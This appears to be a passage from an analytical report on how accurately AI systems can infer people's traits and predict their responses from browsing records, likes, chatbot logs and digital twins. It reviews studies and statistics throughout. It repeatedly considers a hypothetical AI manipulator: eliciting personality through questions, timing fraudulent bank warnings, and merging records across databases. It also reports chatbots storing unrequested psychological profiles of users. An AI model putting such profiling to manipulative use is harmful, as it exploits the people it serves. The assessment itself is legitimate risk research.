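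In *PersonaFingerprint*, Song, Wang and Martin (2026) had language models browse ten real websites as personas such as a bargain hunter or an impatient skimmer. Using only the sizes and timing of the encrypted data packets, a classifier picked the right persona about 84% of the time. Random guessing among its 16 categories would be right about 6% of the time. Song and colleagues don't claim that their agents behave just like people. They also wrote the fifteen main personas to be distinct, while most real people probably browse like a bargain hunter on some days and an impatient skimmer on others.

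*Behavioral Fingerprinting and Navigation Prediction in Web Browsing* (Elsaghbini, Fahs and colleagues, 2026) used the browsing records of 2,148 Germans from October 2018 to predict the next site each person would visit, not their traits. A program without a language model was right 79.4% of the time. Accuracy rose to 79.8% when a language model looked at the person's recent sites and reordered the program's guesses, and to 80.2% when it instead supplied a description of the person's habits. The researchers warn that differences this small could come from chance variation between training runs.

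In the version that scored 80.2%, the language model received a numerical summary that another program had computed, not the list of sites the person had visited, so it could make little use of what it had learned about websites in training. The small gain is therefore weak evidence that language models have nothing to add. But neither this result nor the two simulations shows how well a current language model can infer a real person's values from that person's own browsing.

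### Recognising a person and understanding them

Singling out one person among 8 billion takes only 33 bits of information. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the remaining candidates, so 33 bits are enough to distinguish 2³³, or about 8.6 billion, people.

People's favourite websites supply these bits quickly. *Browsing behavior exposes identities on the Web* (Oliveira, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed the same German records and found that 95% of people had four most-visited domains that nobody else shared as their top four. On average, two or three of a person's favourite sites were enough to rule out everybody else. A tracker that recorded visits to only the 100 most popular domains would still find a unique pattern for 82% of people.

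Picking one person out of 2,148 takes only 11 bits of information, so these figures don't show that four sites would single someone out from all of humanity. In the German data, uniqueness fell slightly as the number of people grew, and adding a fifth site made up for the loss. Recognising someone later also requires their browsing habits to last. Oliveira and colleagues split ten hours of each person's browsing in half and, using each person's ten most-visited sites, could match the two halves for 80% of people. They left testing longer gaps to future work.

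In 89.8% of cases, Elsaghbini and colleagues could match even a single burst of activity, with no pause longer than two seconds, to the right person out of 2,140. They call this an upper bound, because bursts from the same hour could appear in both the training and the test data. They also gave their program each person's demographic details, so browsing alone does not account for all of its success. Some bursts may reflect the person's choices less than the files that a single page loads.

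Suppose Ann's four favourite sites are a bank, an email service, a newspaper in Kiel and a forum for model railway builders. Nobody else in the sample has this combination, so it identifies her. But it doesn't help predict whether the safety leaflet or the cost leaflet would be more likely to persuade her to support the bus lane.

Measured in bits, the same kind of record that comes close to identifying a person reveals very little about one of their basic moral concerns. Whether someone is above or below the median in their concern for purity is one bit of information. The best moral-foundation result of Kalimeri and colleagues amounts to guessing correctly about 62% of the time, which supplies only 0.04 of that bit.

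This happens partly because the two tasks depend on different sites. Rare sites are best for identification. In the German data, the two sites a person visited least were usually enough to identify them, while more than 80% of people shared their most-visited site with somebody else. But a program trained on a table can't infer what a rare site implies about someone's character, because too few other people visited it. A language model could avoid this problem by using information about the site's subject, at least when that subject is related to the trait.

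Even a good estimate of a trait may predict an action poorly. Suppose predictions from browsing correlate with a trait at 0.37, and the trait correlates with an action at 0.3, about the highest correlation that Mischel usually found. If browsing has no other connection with the action, the predictions correlate with the action at 0.37 × 0.3, or about 0.11, which is enough to put 54% of people on the correct side of the median. Browsing can also predict an action more directly. Someone who has spent a week comparing prams is likely to buy one, whatever their personality.

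Identification also helps a manipulator learn more about a person. An AI that recognises Ann in two databases can combine her records, and the second database might hold her messages or purchases.

### How predictable is the next site?

People's browsing is highly repetitive. *Web Routineness and Limits of Predictability* (Kulshrestha, Oliveira and colleagues, 2020) estimates how accurately anyone could predict it. The researchers measured the uncertainty in each person's sequence of sites and used it to calculate the highest possible accuracy, without building a forecaster.

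Entropy measures the uncertainty about which site a person will visit next, in bits per step. If someone uses N sites equally often and in no particular order, each step carries log₂ N bits. Having favourite sites reduces the entropy, because a guess at the favourite is often right. Patterns in the order of visits also reduce it. For example, someone who always alternates between email and Facebook has an entropy of zero, because each visit determines the next. If we ignored the order and counted only how often they visit each site, we would calculate one bit per step.

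To capture such patterns, Kulshrestha and colleagues used the Lempel–Ziv algorithm, a file-compression method that finds stretches of a sequence that have occurred before. The more of a person's history consists of repeats, the more the algorithm can shorten it, and the lower the estimated entropy.

An inequality due to the information theorist Robert Fano then turns entropy into accuracy. If S is the entropy and N the number of different sites in the person's history, the maximum predictability Π is the solution of

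*S = H(Π) + (1 − Π) × log₂(N − 1)*

where H(Π) = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π). The first term is the uncertainty about whether the forecaster's best guess is right. The second covers the cases in which it is wrong, and any of the other N − 1 sites might be the answer. Together they give the most entropy that a sequence can have if its best forecaster is right with probability Π. A sequence with entropy S therefore can't have a forecaster who does better than Π.

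Suppose Ben uses 101 sites. If his visits followed no pattern, the entropy would be 6.7 bits per visit and the best forecaster would be right about 1% of the time. If his habits bring the entropy down to 2.9 bits, the best forecaster could be right at most 70% of the time. At 1.6 bits, the limit is 85%.

For the 1,455 Germans with long enough histories, Kulshrestha and colleagues estimated that the site a person will be on in the next minute of browsing can be predicted with at most 85% accuracy, on average. Much of that accuracy comes from people staying on the same site. Someone who watches a two-hour film online gives the forecaster 119 easy correct predictions. When the task was to predict the next different site, the maximum fell to about 70%, or to about 60% when the researchers left out sites that never took up most of a minute. Elsaghbini and colleagues achieved about 80% accuracy,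 but they did not compare their program with the simple rule that people stay on the same site, so we don't know how much it improved on that rule.

Like the reliability ceiling, these maximums depend on what the forecaster can observe, which here is only the person's past sequence of sites. A forecaster who also knew that Ben's bank had just texted him about a suspicious payment could predict his next visit better than the formula allows.

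A manipulator needs to predict how Ben would respond to a new message, which is harder than predicting his routine. Ben has opened his email thousands of times, so a forecaster can count how often he does it, at what hours and after which other sites, without knowing why. Tom's neighbour used the same method to predict that Tom would refuse to lend his car a fifth time. For a message Ben has never seen, the forecaster has to decide which of his past experiences it resembles and how, and a list of domains gives very little help with that. The message also disturbs the routine that made him predictable, and the records show only what he does when left alone.

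Knowing a person's routine is still useful. If Ben checks his bank account every Friday morning, a fraudster who knows this can send him a fake bank warning then, when he is least likely to find it odd.

### What a better model could and couldn't recover

Many website visits are ambiguous. Kirkizh and colleagues point out that people may gamble online because they have money to spare or because they are short of it. Job sites attract unemployed people, but also professionals who want to follow the job market. A visit to a travel booking site could suggest a cosmopolitan outlook or a nationalist one, depending on where the traveller is going.

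A better model could resolve some of this by combining clues. Suppose that a tenth of people with spare money and a tenth of people in debt visit a gambling site. No model could then infer anything about a person's finances from that visit alone. But if a third of the gamblers in debt also visit a debt-advice site, and only one in thirty of the gamblers with spare money do, then visiting both sites makes the odds that a person is in debt ten times higher than visiting the gambling site alone. A random forest needs many examples to learn that this combination suggests debt, while a language model may have learned it already.

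Other ambiguities arise because the record is incomplete. Kalimeri and colleagues mention two people who spend equal time on Wikipedia. If the log contains only the domain, no model can determine which of them was reading about chemotherapy. Resolving this requires the full addresses, which an AI built into the browser would have.

Shared devices cause a similar problem. If Ann and her husband use one laptop, its history mixes their browsing and describes neither of them accurately. The finding that short bursts of browsing are recognisable suggests that a good model could partly separate the two. But this would be harder than telling strangers apart, because couples tend to use the same bank, read the same local news and plan the same holidays.

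A browsing log leaves out much of a person's life. In *Exposed* (2025), which tracked 1,134 American adults for a month, 65 people did nothing online on the monitored device, though they presumably had an ordinary month. Kalimeri and colleagues logged either a person's desktop or their phone, never both. Park and colleagues recorded phones only when they used the mobile network, so they missed anything their 61 participants did over home Wi-Fi. Even a complete log would show which pages a person visited but not how they reacted, so someone who read an article about vaccines with approval would leave the same entry as someone who read it in disgust.

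A more intelligent model could fill in some of these gaps. It might infer from a run of late-night visits that someone is sleeping badly. But it could not detect an argument with a sister if neither the argument nor its consequences changed what the person did online.

People in these studies also knew that researchers were tracking their browsing, and Kalimeri and colleagues and Kirkizh and colleagues acknowledge that this may have changed how they browsed. An AI that tracked people secretly would avoid this problem, so in this respect the studies may understate what browsing reveals.

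The shortage of people with both browsing records and test scores is the easiest of these limits to overcome. Song and colleagues say they used simulated users because collecting labelled traffic from real ones requires a lot of equipment and careful consent procedures, and still covers only some kinds of browsing. The studies of real people's traits and attitudes described above had between 61 and 7,633 participants. A language model needs fewer examples because it already encodes information about what people read and why. A large technology company could also persuade a million of its users to fill in a questionnaire, which would require no advance in AI.

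But a manipulator would get more from data that pairs people's browsing records with their reactions to particular messages, which none of these studies collected. With such data, a model could learn directly which visits are associated with being persuaded by the cost leaflet, without first guessing at anyone's character.

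## Do likes, chat logs and other records reveal more?

A browsing log shows that someone opened an article about vaccines, but not whether they agreed with it. A Facebook like records approval, and in the early 2010s researchers could collect likes from tens of thousands of volunteers who had also taken personality tests. Chat logs contain even more information, because people write to chatbots in their own words about whatever is on their minds.

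Most researchers who study these records try to predict the Big Five, the personality traits that psychologists measure most often: openness to experience (curiosity and imagination), conscientiousness (being organised and dependable), extraversion (being outgoing), agreeableness (being kind and cooperative) and neuroticism (being prone to worry and distress). Some researchers reverse the last one and call it emotional stability. People rate how well statements such as "is outgoing, sociable" describe them on a questionnaire, and their answers give a score on each trait.

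### Facebook likes

Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) analysed likes from 58,466 Americans in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*. They used the same method as the browsing studies, but with 55,814 liked items instead of websites, and compressed those items into 100 components.

The models distinguished Democrats from Republicans with an AUROC of 85%, compared with the 70% that Kalimeri and colleagues got from browsing. Their personality predictions had a correlation of 0.43 with openness, 0.40 with extraversion, and 0.30 or less with the other three traits. Obvious clues were rare. For example, fewer than 5% of the users labelled as gay had liked an explicitly gay page, so the models had to combine weak evidence from popular likes, such as Britney Spears. Additional likes improved the predictions, but by less and less.

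Kosinski and colleagues argue that a person's likes are roughly as informative about openness as their score on a personality test. They base this on the likes predicting openness with a correlation of 0.43, not far below the openness questionnaire's test-retest reliability of 0.50. The two figures are close partly because the questionnaire, which had only 20 questions for all five traits, was so unreliable. By the formula for the reliability ceiling, an error-free predictor could have reached √0.5, or 0.71. For the other traits, the correlations were only about half the questionnaire's reliability.

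Two years later, *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) compared a model's personality judgments with those of people who knew the participants. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with participants' own scores, compared with 0.49 for their Facebook friends' ratings. The model needed about 10 likes to do better than a colleague, 70 to do better than a friend and 300 to do better than a spouse.

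The model had an advantage in this comparison because it had learned from thousands of other people's answers how likes relate to scores on this questionnaire, whereas each friend had only their own idea of what counts as "outgoing".

The rise from 0.43 or less in the first study to 0.56 in the second may come mostly from a more reliable questionnaire rather than a better model. The second study's questionnaire had 100 questions, so its scores should contain less random error. If its reliability was 0.8 instead of 0.5, the same predictions that correlated with the old openness score at 0.43 would correlate with the new one at 0.43 × √(0.8/0.5), or 0.54.

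Other researchers mostly got lower figures. In 2018 Danny Azucar, Davide Marengo and Michele Settanni pooled the results of studies that predicted the Big Five personality traits from social media. The average correlations ranged from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion. Accuracy improved when researchers combined several kinds of record, and an AI with access to someone's phone could easily do the same.

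### ChatGPT histories

In *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) collected 62,090 chats from 668 ChatGPT users. They trained a small language model, RoBERTa-base, to place people at one of three levels on each personality trait. News reports such as Desmarais's *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* gave its accuracy as "up to 61%". GeekWeek's Polish report, *AI poprawnie odgaduje osobowość na podstawie czatów. Może tobą manipulować*, gave a range from 35.0% to 61.8%, depending on the data.

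These figures mean little unless we know how often a program could be right by guessing. If a third of users are at each level, guessing is right 33% of the time. But if 60% of users are at the middle level of agreeableness, a program that answers "middle" for everybody is right 60% of the time without reading any chats. If the groups were equal, 61% accuracy would require predictions that correlate with the true scores at about 0.75, far better than the 0.56 from likes. It is more likely that the groups were unequal and that part of the 61% came from guessing the most common level.

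Cögendez and colleagues claim only that their models did better than chance "in multiple cases". In their example, chats about relationships and personal reflection improved accuracy in predicting extraversion by 44% relative to the baseline. If the baseline was 33%, accuracy rose to 48%, about what a correlation of 0.47 would produce. The researchers presumably chose one of their better results to cite, so most other combinations of trait and topic probably did worse.

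The press also disagreed about which traits were easiest to predict. Desmarais and GeekWeek name agreeableness and emotional stability, with conscientiousness the hardest. Infobae's *¿La inteligencia artificial puede deducir la personalidad de los usuarios?* (2026) names extraversion and neuroticism. Since neuroticism is emotional stability reversed, they disagree only on whether the other easiest trait is agreeableness or extraversion. Both could be correct if agreeableness had the highest raw accuracy because most people were at the same level, while predictions of extraversion improved most over guessing.

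The topic of a conversation affects which personality traits it reveals. Infobae quotes Zufferey as saying that people who discuss their relationships with a chatbot reveal more about their extraversion. Conversations about religion reveal more about conscientiousness, because they tend to raise moral dilemmas and questions of duty. Predictions were also more accurate with longer chat histories.

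RoBERTa-base dates from 2019 and can process only a few hundred words at a time. A current language model could process months of someone's chats together and detect, for instance, that they keep asking for help with apologies. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, came closer to testing this, though for demographics rather than personality. They collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan and removed messages in which users stated details such as their age or religion. They then had the language model Llama 3.3 infer each person's country, gender and age group from the rest.

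F1 measures accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses members of a group or wrongly includes others. Llama's F1 score was 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group. The first 5% of a person's history contained most of the information about country and gender.

Llama's mistakes followed stereotypes. It tended to treat technical questions as a sign that the user was a man and fluent English as a sign that the user was American. It classified half of the women as men and did not correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. An earlier section suggested that language models could use general knowledge to interpret clues too rare for a statistical program to learn from. But these results show that relying on general knowledge about groups leads to more mistakes about people who are unusual for their group. A better model might rely less on stereotypes, but a manipulator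 using this one would misread many of the people for whom an individual approach matters most.

Zaman and Garimella also had Google search and YouTube histories for 212 of the Indian participants. Searches were better for inferring religion and income, while ChatGPT logs were better for inferring age, education and voting preference.

A company that runs a chatbot also has the messages that Zaman and Garimella removed, so an AI with access to them often wouldn't need to infer personal information, because users have already disclosed it. Before the removal, 34.5% of users' messages contained personal information, and half of the users had disclosed some within the first 14% of their history.

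### Why tests on speech and writing disagree

Other researchers have asked language models to infer personality from interviews, diaries and conversations arranged for the purpose. Their results differ widely.

In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024), participants talked to ChatGPT, which was instructed to find out about their personality, chat like an acquaintance or behave like an ordinary assistant, depending on the condition. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (2025), Zhu, Jin and Coifman gave three language models transcripts of interviews in which 518 American adults described recent emotional and social experiences. The next table compares both studies' results with those from Facebook. All the correlations are with people's own questionnaire answers.

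| Basis of the judgement | Correlation | People on the correct side of the median |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook likes (Youyou and colleagues) | 0.56 | 69% |
| A Facebook friend's ratings (Youyou and colleagues) | 0.49 | 66% |
| Talk with a chatbot that asks about personality | 0.44 | 64% |
| Talk with a chatbot acting as an acquaintance | 0.25 | 58% |
| Talk with a chatbot acting as an assistant | 0.13 | 54% |
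| Interviews, best trait and model (Zhu and colleagues) | 0.25 | 58% |

By contrast, *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026) reports strong agreement between language models' personality scores and people's own. Seven commercial models scored people on what they said in daily video diaries or when speaking their thoughts aloud. The models' scores agreed with people's own at least about as well as scores from friends and family typically do. A University of Michigan press release about the study, *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*, says that the AI ratings often matched people's own better than ratings from friends or family did, but also that the study did not test how the AI compares with friends and family. The comparison therefore seems to be with agreement levels found in other research. The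 study was also fairly small, with just over 160 participants.

Studies disagree partly because in some of them nobody was trying to draw out the person's personality. The chatbot experiment shows this most clearly, since ChatGPT did the judging in every condition. When it asked relevant questions, the average correlation was more than three times as high as when it acted as an assistant. Someone who asks for help with a spreadsheet reveals little about how anxious they are. But a manipulator can ask questions that draw out useful information. To find out whether Ann worries a lot, for example, a chatbot could ask how she slept.

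This can't explain why Wright and colleagues did better than Zhu and colleagues, because neither group's material came from questions about personality. But Zhu's interviewers followed a script, and the participants came from studies of how people adjust to difficult events. When everyone answers the same questions about a bad time in their life, their answers may reflect that time more than their usual character. A possible sign of this is that the models' ratings of extraversion correlated negatively with participants' ratings of themselves, although strangers usually find extraversion one of the easiest traits to judge. Daily diaries also cover several days, so a person's unusual moods partly cancel out.

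More text helps, up to a point. When Zhu and colleagues gave a model only the first 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), most correlations were below 0.06. With 1,000 tokens, the best reached 0.22. Giving the model the entire interview did not improve them further, so the low correlations weren't mainly due to a lack of text.

Zhu and colleagues also used a questionnaire with only two questions for each trait. This probably lowered the correlations, but not by enough to explain the gap. If its reliability was 0.6 and a long questionnaire's would have been 0.85, the long one would have raised the best correlation only from 0.25 to 0.25 × √(0.85/0.6), or about 0.30.

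Results also depend on how researchers use the models. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* compares several methods on a large set of written answers. Models fine-tuned on examples agreed most with people's questionnaire scores, and models without any special training agreed least. Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Wright and colleagues fine-tuned their models, but Wright and colleagues got their best results by averaging the scores of several models, which can help when the models make different mistakes. Running one model repeatedly would have done little for Zhu and colleagues, because the model they reran gave nearly the same scores, and so made nearly the same mistakes, each time.

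### Is a questionnaire score the right target?

All of these correlations measure accuracy against people's own answers, but people may not know themselves well, or may want to look good. For example, someone whose friends are all extremely sociable may describe herself as reserved when everyone else finds her outgoing. An AI that understood her better than she understood herself would get a lower score for disagreeing with her.

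What people express in a text may also differ from what they report about themselves. Someone can sound cheerful in a diary entry but describe herself as gloomy on a questionnaire, and reading the entry more skilfully may not resolve the difference.

A better test is how well each personality judgement predicts other facts about the person. Youyou and colleagues found that their model's judgements predicted outcomes such as substance use, political attitudes and physical health better than friends' judgements did, and for some outcomes better than people's own questionnaire scores. This is some evidence that a model can capture information about people that a questionnaire misses, though it doesn't show that the model judged their personalities well. For example, liking pages about beer may reveal that someone drinks without revealing much about their personality.

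Five scores are also a limited description of a person. If a questionnaire distinguished five levels of each trait, it could sort people into 5⁵, or 3,125, groups. If the world's population were spread evenly among them, each group would contain more than two million people. A language model can instead keep a written description as long and specific as the task requires. It might record that Ann distrusts lenders because her brother went bankrupt, and that she answers messages late at night. No personality questionnaire would record either fact, but both could help a manipulator.

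Chatbots already keep notes of this sort. InternetUA's *ChatGPT складає психологічний профіль кожного користувача* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes a study of ChatGPT's stored memories about its users. The researchers examined 2,050 entries from 65 people. ChatGPT had created 96% of them without being asked, and 52% contained psychological details about the user. Some entries were guesses. When one person asked for bands similar to Nirvana, ChatGPT reasonably inferred and recorded that the person loved Nirvana, but the person might have been choosing music for a friend.

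A long description of someone can be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. In 1948 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave each of his students a personality sketch that he said was based on their own test results. On average they rated its accuracy above four out of five, but they had all received the same sketch. So we have to judge an AI's account of Ann by whether predictions based on it come true more often than predictions made without it, not by how detailed it is or whether she recognises herself in it.

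Low correlations with the Big Five are evidence that existing systems can't infer a reliable personality profile from whatever records are available, but they can't show that an AI is unable to understand individuals.

### How much a trait says about one act

Even perfect knowledge of a trait would leave most single acts hard to predict. In the earlier example of a trait that correlates with an act at 0.3, predicting the trait from browsing puts 54% of people on the correct side of the median for the act. Predicting the trait as accurately as likes allow would raise this to 55%, and knowing it exactly would raise it to 60%.

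Using several traits together improves the prediction. If all five traits were unrelated and each correlated with the act at 0.3, their combined correlation would be √(5 × 0.3²), or 0.67, enough to place 73% of people correctly. But it would be unusual for an act to correlate this strongly with all five traits. If an AI could estimate each trait only as accurately as the study did from likes, the combined correlation would fall to 0.56 × 0.67, or 0.38, and the AI would place about 62% of people correctly.

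Traits also predict average behaviour better than they predict single acts. If a trait correlates at 0.3 with each act, and the acts correlate at 0.3 with one another, the trait's correlation with the average of 30 acts is 0.3/√((1 + 29 × 0.3)/30), or about 0.53. A personality profile could therefore help a manipulator predict which employees will tend to break rules over the next year.

To predict a single act, it may help more to know a person's present state than their general traits. *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* describes a way to estimate that state. Participants recorded a video of about a minute each day, and language models rated, for example, how hostile or withdrawn they had been that day. A chatbot that someone talks to every evening could do the same without asking for a diary.

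Particular facts about a person can matter more than traits or moods. If Ann tells a chatbot that her landlord is selling her flat and she has six weeks to leave, a fraudster who reads the conversation has good reason to think she will open an email about a cheap flat nearby, even if he doesn't know how agreeable she is.

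## How well can a model of one person predict that person's responses?

Digital twins, language models that answer as a particular real person would, predict that person's responses directly rather than through personality scores. Researchers can ask the twin and the person the same questions and compare their answers, so twins are the most direct test so far of how well AI can predict individuals.

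### How researchers build and score a twin

Researchers can make most digital twins without specially training a language model. They put a person's interview or survey answers in the model's prompt, tell the model to imitate that person, and ask it a question whose real answer they left out of the prompt.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is based on interviews with 1,052 American adults about their lives and opinions. An AI system asked the questions aloud, and the interviews averaged about two hours. Participants also filled in surveys and played games for money, and repeated both two weeks later. The main test used 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey that covers politics, religion, family and confidence in institutions.

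The study's first version became known for reporting 85% accuracy for the twins built from interviews. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI copies of people, points out that this figure is relative. The twins matched people's answers 85% as often as people matched their own answers two weeks later, not 85% of the time. A revised version of the study, with twins built on the newer model Claude Opus 5.5, gives raw figures instead. The last column of the table divides them by people's own consistency.

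| Source of the prediction | Same answer as the person | Relative to people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| The most common answer, for everybody | 59.3% | 75% |
| Twin with demographic facts only | 60.4% | 76% |
| Twin with the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Twin with the interview and surveys | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

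Relative accuracy makes the twins look better than they are, because a program with no information about a person scores 75% by giving the most common answer. Adding the person's age, sex, race and politics barely raised that score. The interview closed half the gap between that score and people's own consistency, and the interview and surveys together closed two-thirds of it.

Some of this success came from looking up answers in the interviews. Park and colleagues had removed survey questions that duplicated interview questions, but the interviews still stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Using the interviews this way is still prediction and would help a manipulator, but it works best on questions about the facts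 of someone's life.

The other well-known set of twins comes from Twin-2K-500 (2025), a public dataset by Olivier Toubia and colleagues. It contains about 2,000 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions on subjects such as personality, reasoning and attitudes to money. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports that these twins were 72% accurate on questions they had not seen, which is 88% of people's consistency with their own answers when asked again.

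The 72% is not comparable with the figures in the table, because the two teams define accuracy differently. On the General Social Survey, Park and colleagues counted exact matches. The Twin-2K-500 score gives partial credit for near misses:

*accuracy = 1 − (average distance between the twin's answer and the person's) / (length of the scale)*

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and their twin answers 6, the twin is off by one step out of a possible six, so it scores 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83.

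### The Columbia mega-study

Researchers had tested both sets of twins mostly on established surveys and famous experiments, descriptions of which may have been in the language models' training data. Peng and colleagues therefore ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of the original Twin-2K-500 participants. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share a particular article or apply for a particular job. The researchers preregistered these outcomes, publishing the list before they collected the data, so they could not later pick the ones that suited them.

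The researchers gave each twin its human counterpart's earlier answers to over 500 questions, about 128,000 characters of text. For comparison, they ran the same model with only 14 demographic facts about each person, and with no personal information. The table gives the average results. Its last column converts each correlation into the share of people placed on the correct side of the median.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people | Correct side of the median |
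|---|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 | 50% |
| None (language model) | 0.734 | 0.080 | 53% |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 | 55% |
| Over 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 | 56% |

The model with no personal information has a correlation above zero only because some participants saw different versions of a question, and its predictions could vary with the version.

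The 500 answers raised accuracy by 0.002 over the demographic facts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They reliably improved the correlation, but if we convert the averages, the improvement amounts to placing about one or two more people in every hundred on the correct side of the median.

The twins' answers also varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answer was on average 0.252 away from the real person's, 0.175 from the answer the model gave with no personal information, and 0.132 from the answer it gave with demographic facts alone. Most of what made a twin's answers distinctive therefore came from stereotypes based on the person's age, income, politics and other demographic facts.

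Correlations were higher for outcomes related to personality and conflict, and lower for political ones. They were also lower where one answer would make a person look better than another, apparently because the twins tended to give the respectable answer. These cases would often matter to a manipulator, since people rarely need much persuading to do what already makes them look good.

### High accuracy without telling anyone apart

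Twins can have an accuracy of 0.748 and a correlation of only 0.20 because accuracy measures how close their answers are to people's real answers, while correlation measures how well they track the differences between people. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara rate how much control they feel over their lives on a scale from 1 to 7. One set of twins gives the typical answer for everybody, which may be close to each person's rating but doesn't show who feels more control. Another set ranks the three people correctly but answers one point too high for each.

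| | Real answer | Typical-answer twins | Too-high twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Ben | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Cara | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| *Accuracy* | | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| *Correlation across people* | | 0 | 1 |

The typical-answer twins are more accurate, although they predict the same answer for Ann and Cara. (A correlation is undefined when every prediction is the same, and Peng and colleagues count such cases as zero.) The too-high twins fully capture how the three people differ. Anyone with a few real answers could notice that these twins' predictions are one point too high and correct them, but no such correction would help the typical-answer twins.

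A program can match the mega-study's accuracy without knowing anything about individuals. If people's answers are spread evenly over a scale from 0 to 100, a program that always answers 50 misses by 25 points on average and scores 0.75. For one outcome in the mega-study, a rating of lack of control, giving the model a person's full set of answers instead of demographic facts raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

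Which score matters depends on what the manipulator wants. If 95% of people will click on a parcel-delivery notice, it only needs to predict the typical response. To find the few who would agree to something unusual, or to treat Ann differently from Cara, it needs predictions that correlate with the differences between people.

Even a high correlation can be misleading if researchers calculate it across questions instead of across people. For example, Ann and Ben might rate three statements from 1 to 7: that friendship matters, that buses are comfortable and that littering is fine. Ann answers 7, 4 and 1, and Ben answers 6, 5 and 2. A model that predicts 6, 4 and 2 for both of them correlates at 1.00 with Ann's answers and 0.96 with Ben's. The correlations are high because Ann and Ben both rate friendship highest and littering lowest, but the model predicts none of the differences between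 them.

The personality results of Park and colleagues seem to have this problem. Their twins reproduced each participant's five trait scores with a correlation of 0.86. Youyou and colleagues got only 0.56 from Facebook likes, but they compared people on one trait at a time, which is harder. Twins given only demographic facts reached 0.73, even though their average error was 0.65 points on a five-point scale, the same as predicting the sample average for everybody. The interview and surveys together reduced the average error to 0.47, so the richer data did help somewhat.

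In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) calculated both kinds of correlation with newer models and the Twin-2K-500 data. The correlations across one person's answers to different questions were medium to large. Most of the correlations across different people's answers to the same question were below 0.30, and in about half of the tasks they were no better than a random baseline.

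### Why some twins do much better

In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) got much higher correlations across people. They built twins of 500 participants in the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey, and set aside 183 of its questions as a test. One of their models had a correlation of 0.30 when given only demographic facts. Adding each person's answers to 728 other questions raised it to 0.59, enough to place 70% of people on the correct side of the median.

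Better models can't explain this, because Kinzinger and Hartmann used open models small enough to run on a single graphics processor. They suggest that the German survey captures more of what distinguishes people than the personality and reasoning tests in Twin-2K-500 do. Another likely reason is that they drew the test questions at random from the same survey as the twins' information. Although they had removed near-duplicates, a twin given someone's job and weekly hours can still estimate their pay fairly well. Large differences in circumstances also make people easier to tell apart, and the survey includes many recent migrants and refugees. About a fifth of the test questions concerned migration and integration.

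The General Social Survey results fit this explanation. There too, the twins had the person's answers to other questions from the same survey. On questions with ordered answers, the answers of Park and colleagues' best twins correlated with people's answers at 0.64, presumably across people, compared with 0.76 for people's own answers two weeks later. So twins seem good at filling in a missing answer when they already have the surrounding ones, and much worse at predicting what someone will do in a situation unlike any in their records.

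The twins were worse at predicting choices in games with real money. In one, a participant decided how much of a sum to share with a stranger. With choices on a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.29 for twins built from interviews and surveys, and 0.27 for twins with only demographic facts. Guessing the average choice every time gave an error of 0.28. People's own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21, so there was something stable to predict, but the two-hour interviews did not reveal it. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express without showing how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake.

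This is a problem for a would-be manipulator, who usually wants people to do something, such as transfer money, rather than answer questions. But a manipulator could use information these twins lacked about how someone had behaved in similar situations.

### Predicting how a person reacts to a message

*Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins* (Han, Devkota and colleagues, 2026) studied a task closer to the manipulator's. Each of 301 young American smokers rated ten messages about quitting smoking, using five-point scales for the quality of the content and for how much the message would help them cope with cravings or quit. The researchers gave a language model acting as each person's "digital twin" that person's characteristics and their ratings of seven messages, then asked it to predict their ratings of the other three.

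The best twins gave exactly the right rating 45–49% of the time, depending on the scale. Language models without the person's earlier ratings were right at most 39% of the time, and conventional statistical models at most 38%. The best twins had a Cohen's kappa between 0.24 and 0.30, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance, 1 is perfect).

It isn't clear that the twins learned which messages suit which smokers. None of the programs they beat used a person's own earlier ratings, which show whether someone is a generous or harsh judge in general. If Ben has rated seven messages "very good", "very good" is a sensible guess for the eighth, even without reading it. The twins may have learned only each person's general tendency, and not the person-by-message interaction described earlier, which tailoring needs. A simple check would be to compare the twins with a program that predicts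 the person's own average rating, adjusted for how well other people liked the message.

A rating of how helpful a message would be is also different from the message's effect. Han and colleagues cite research that links such ratings to later changes in beliefs, intentions and smoking, but a smoker can rate a message as helpful and still smoke.

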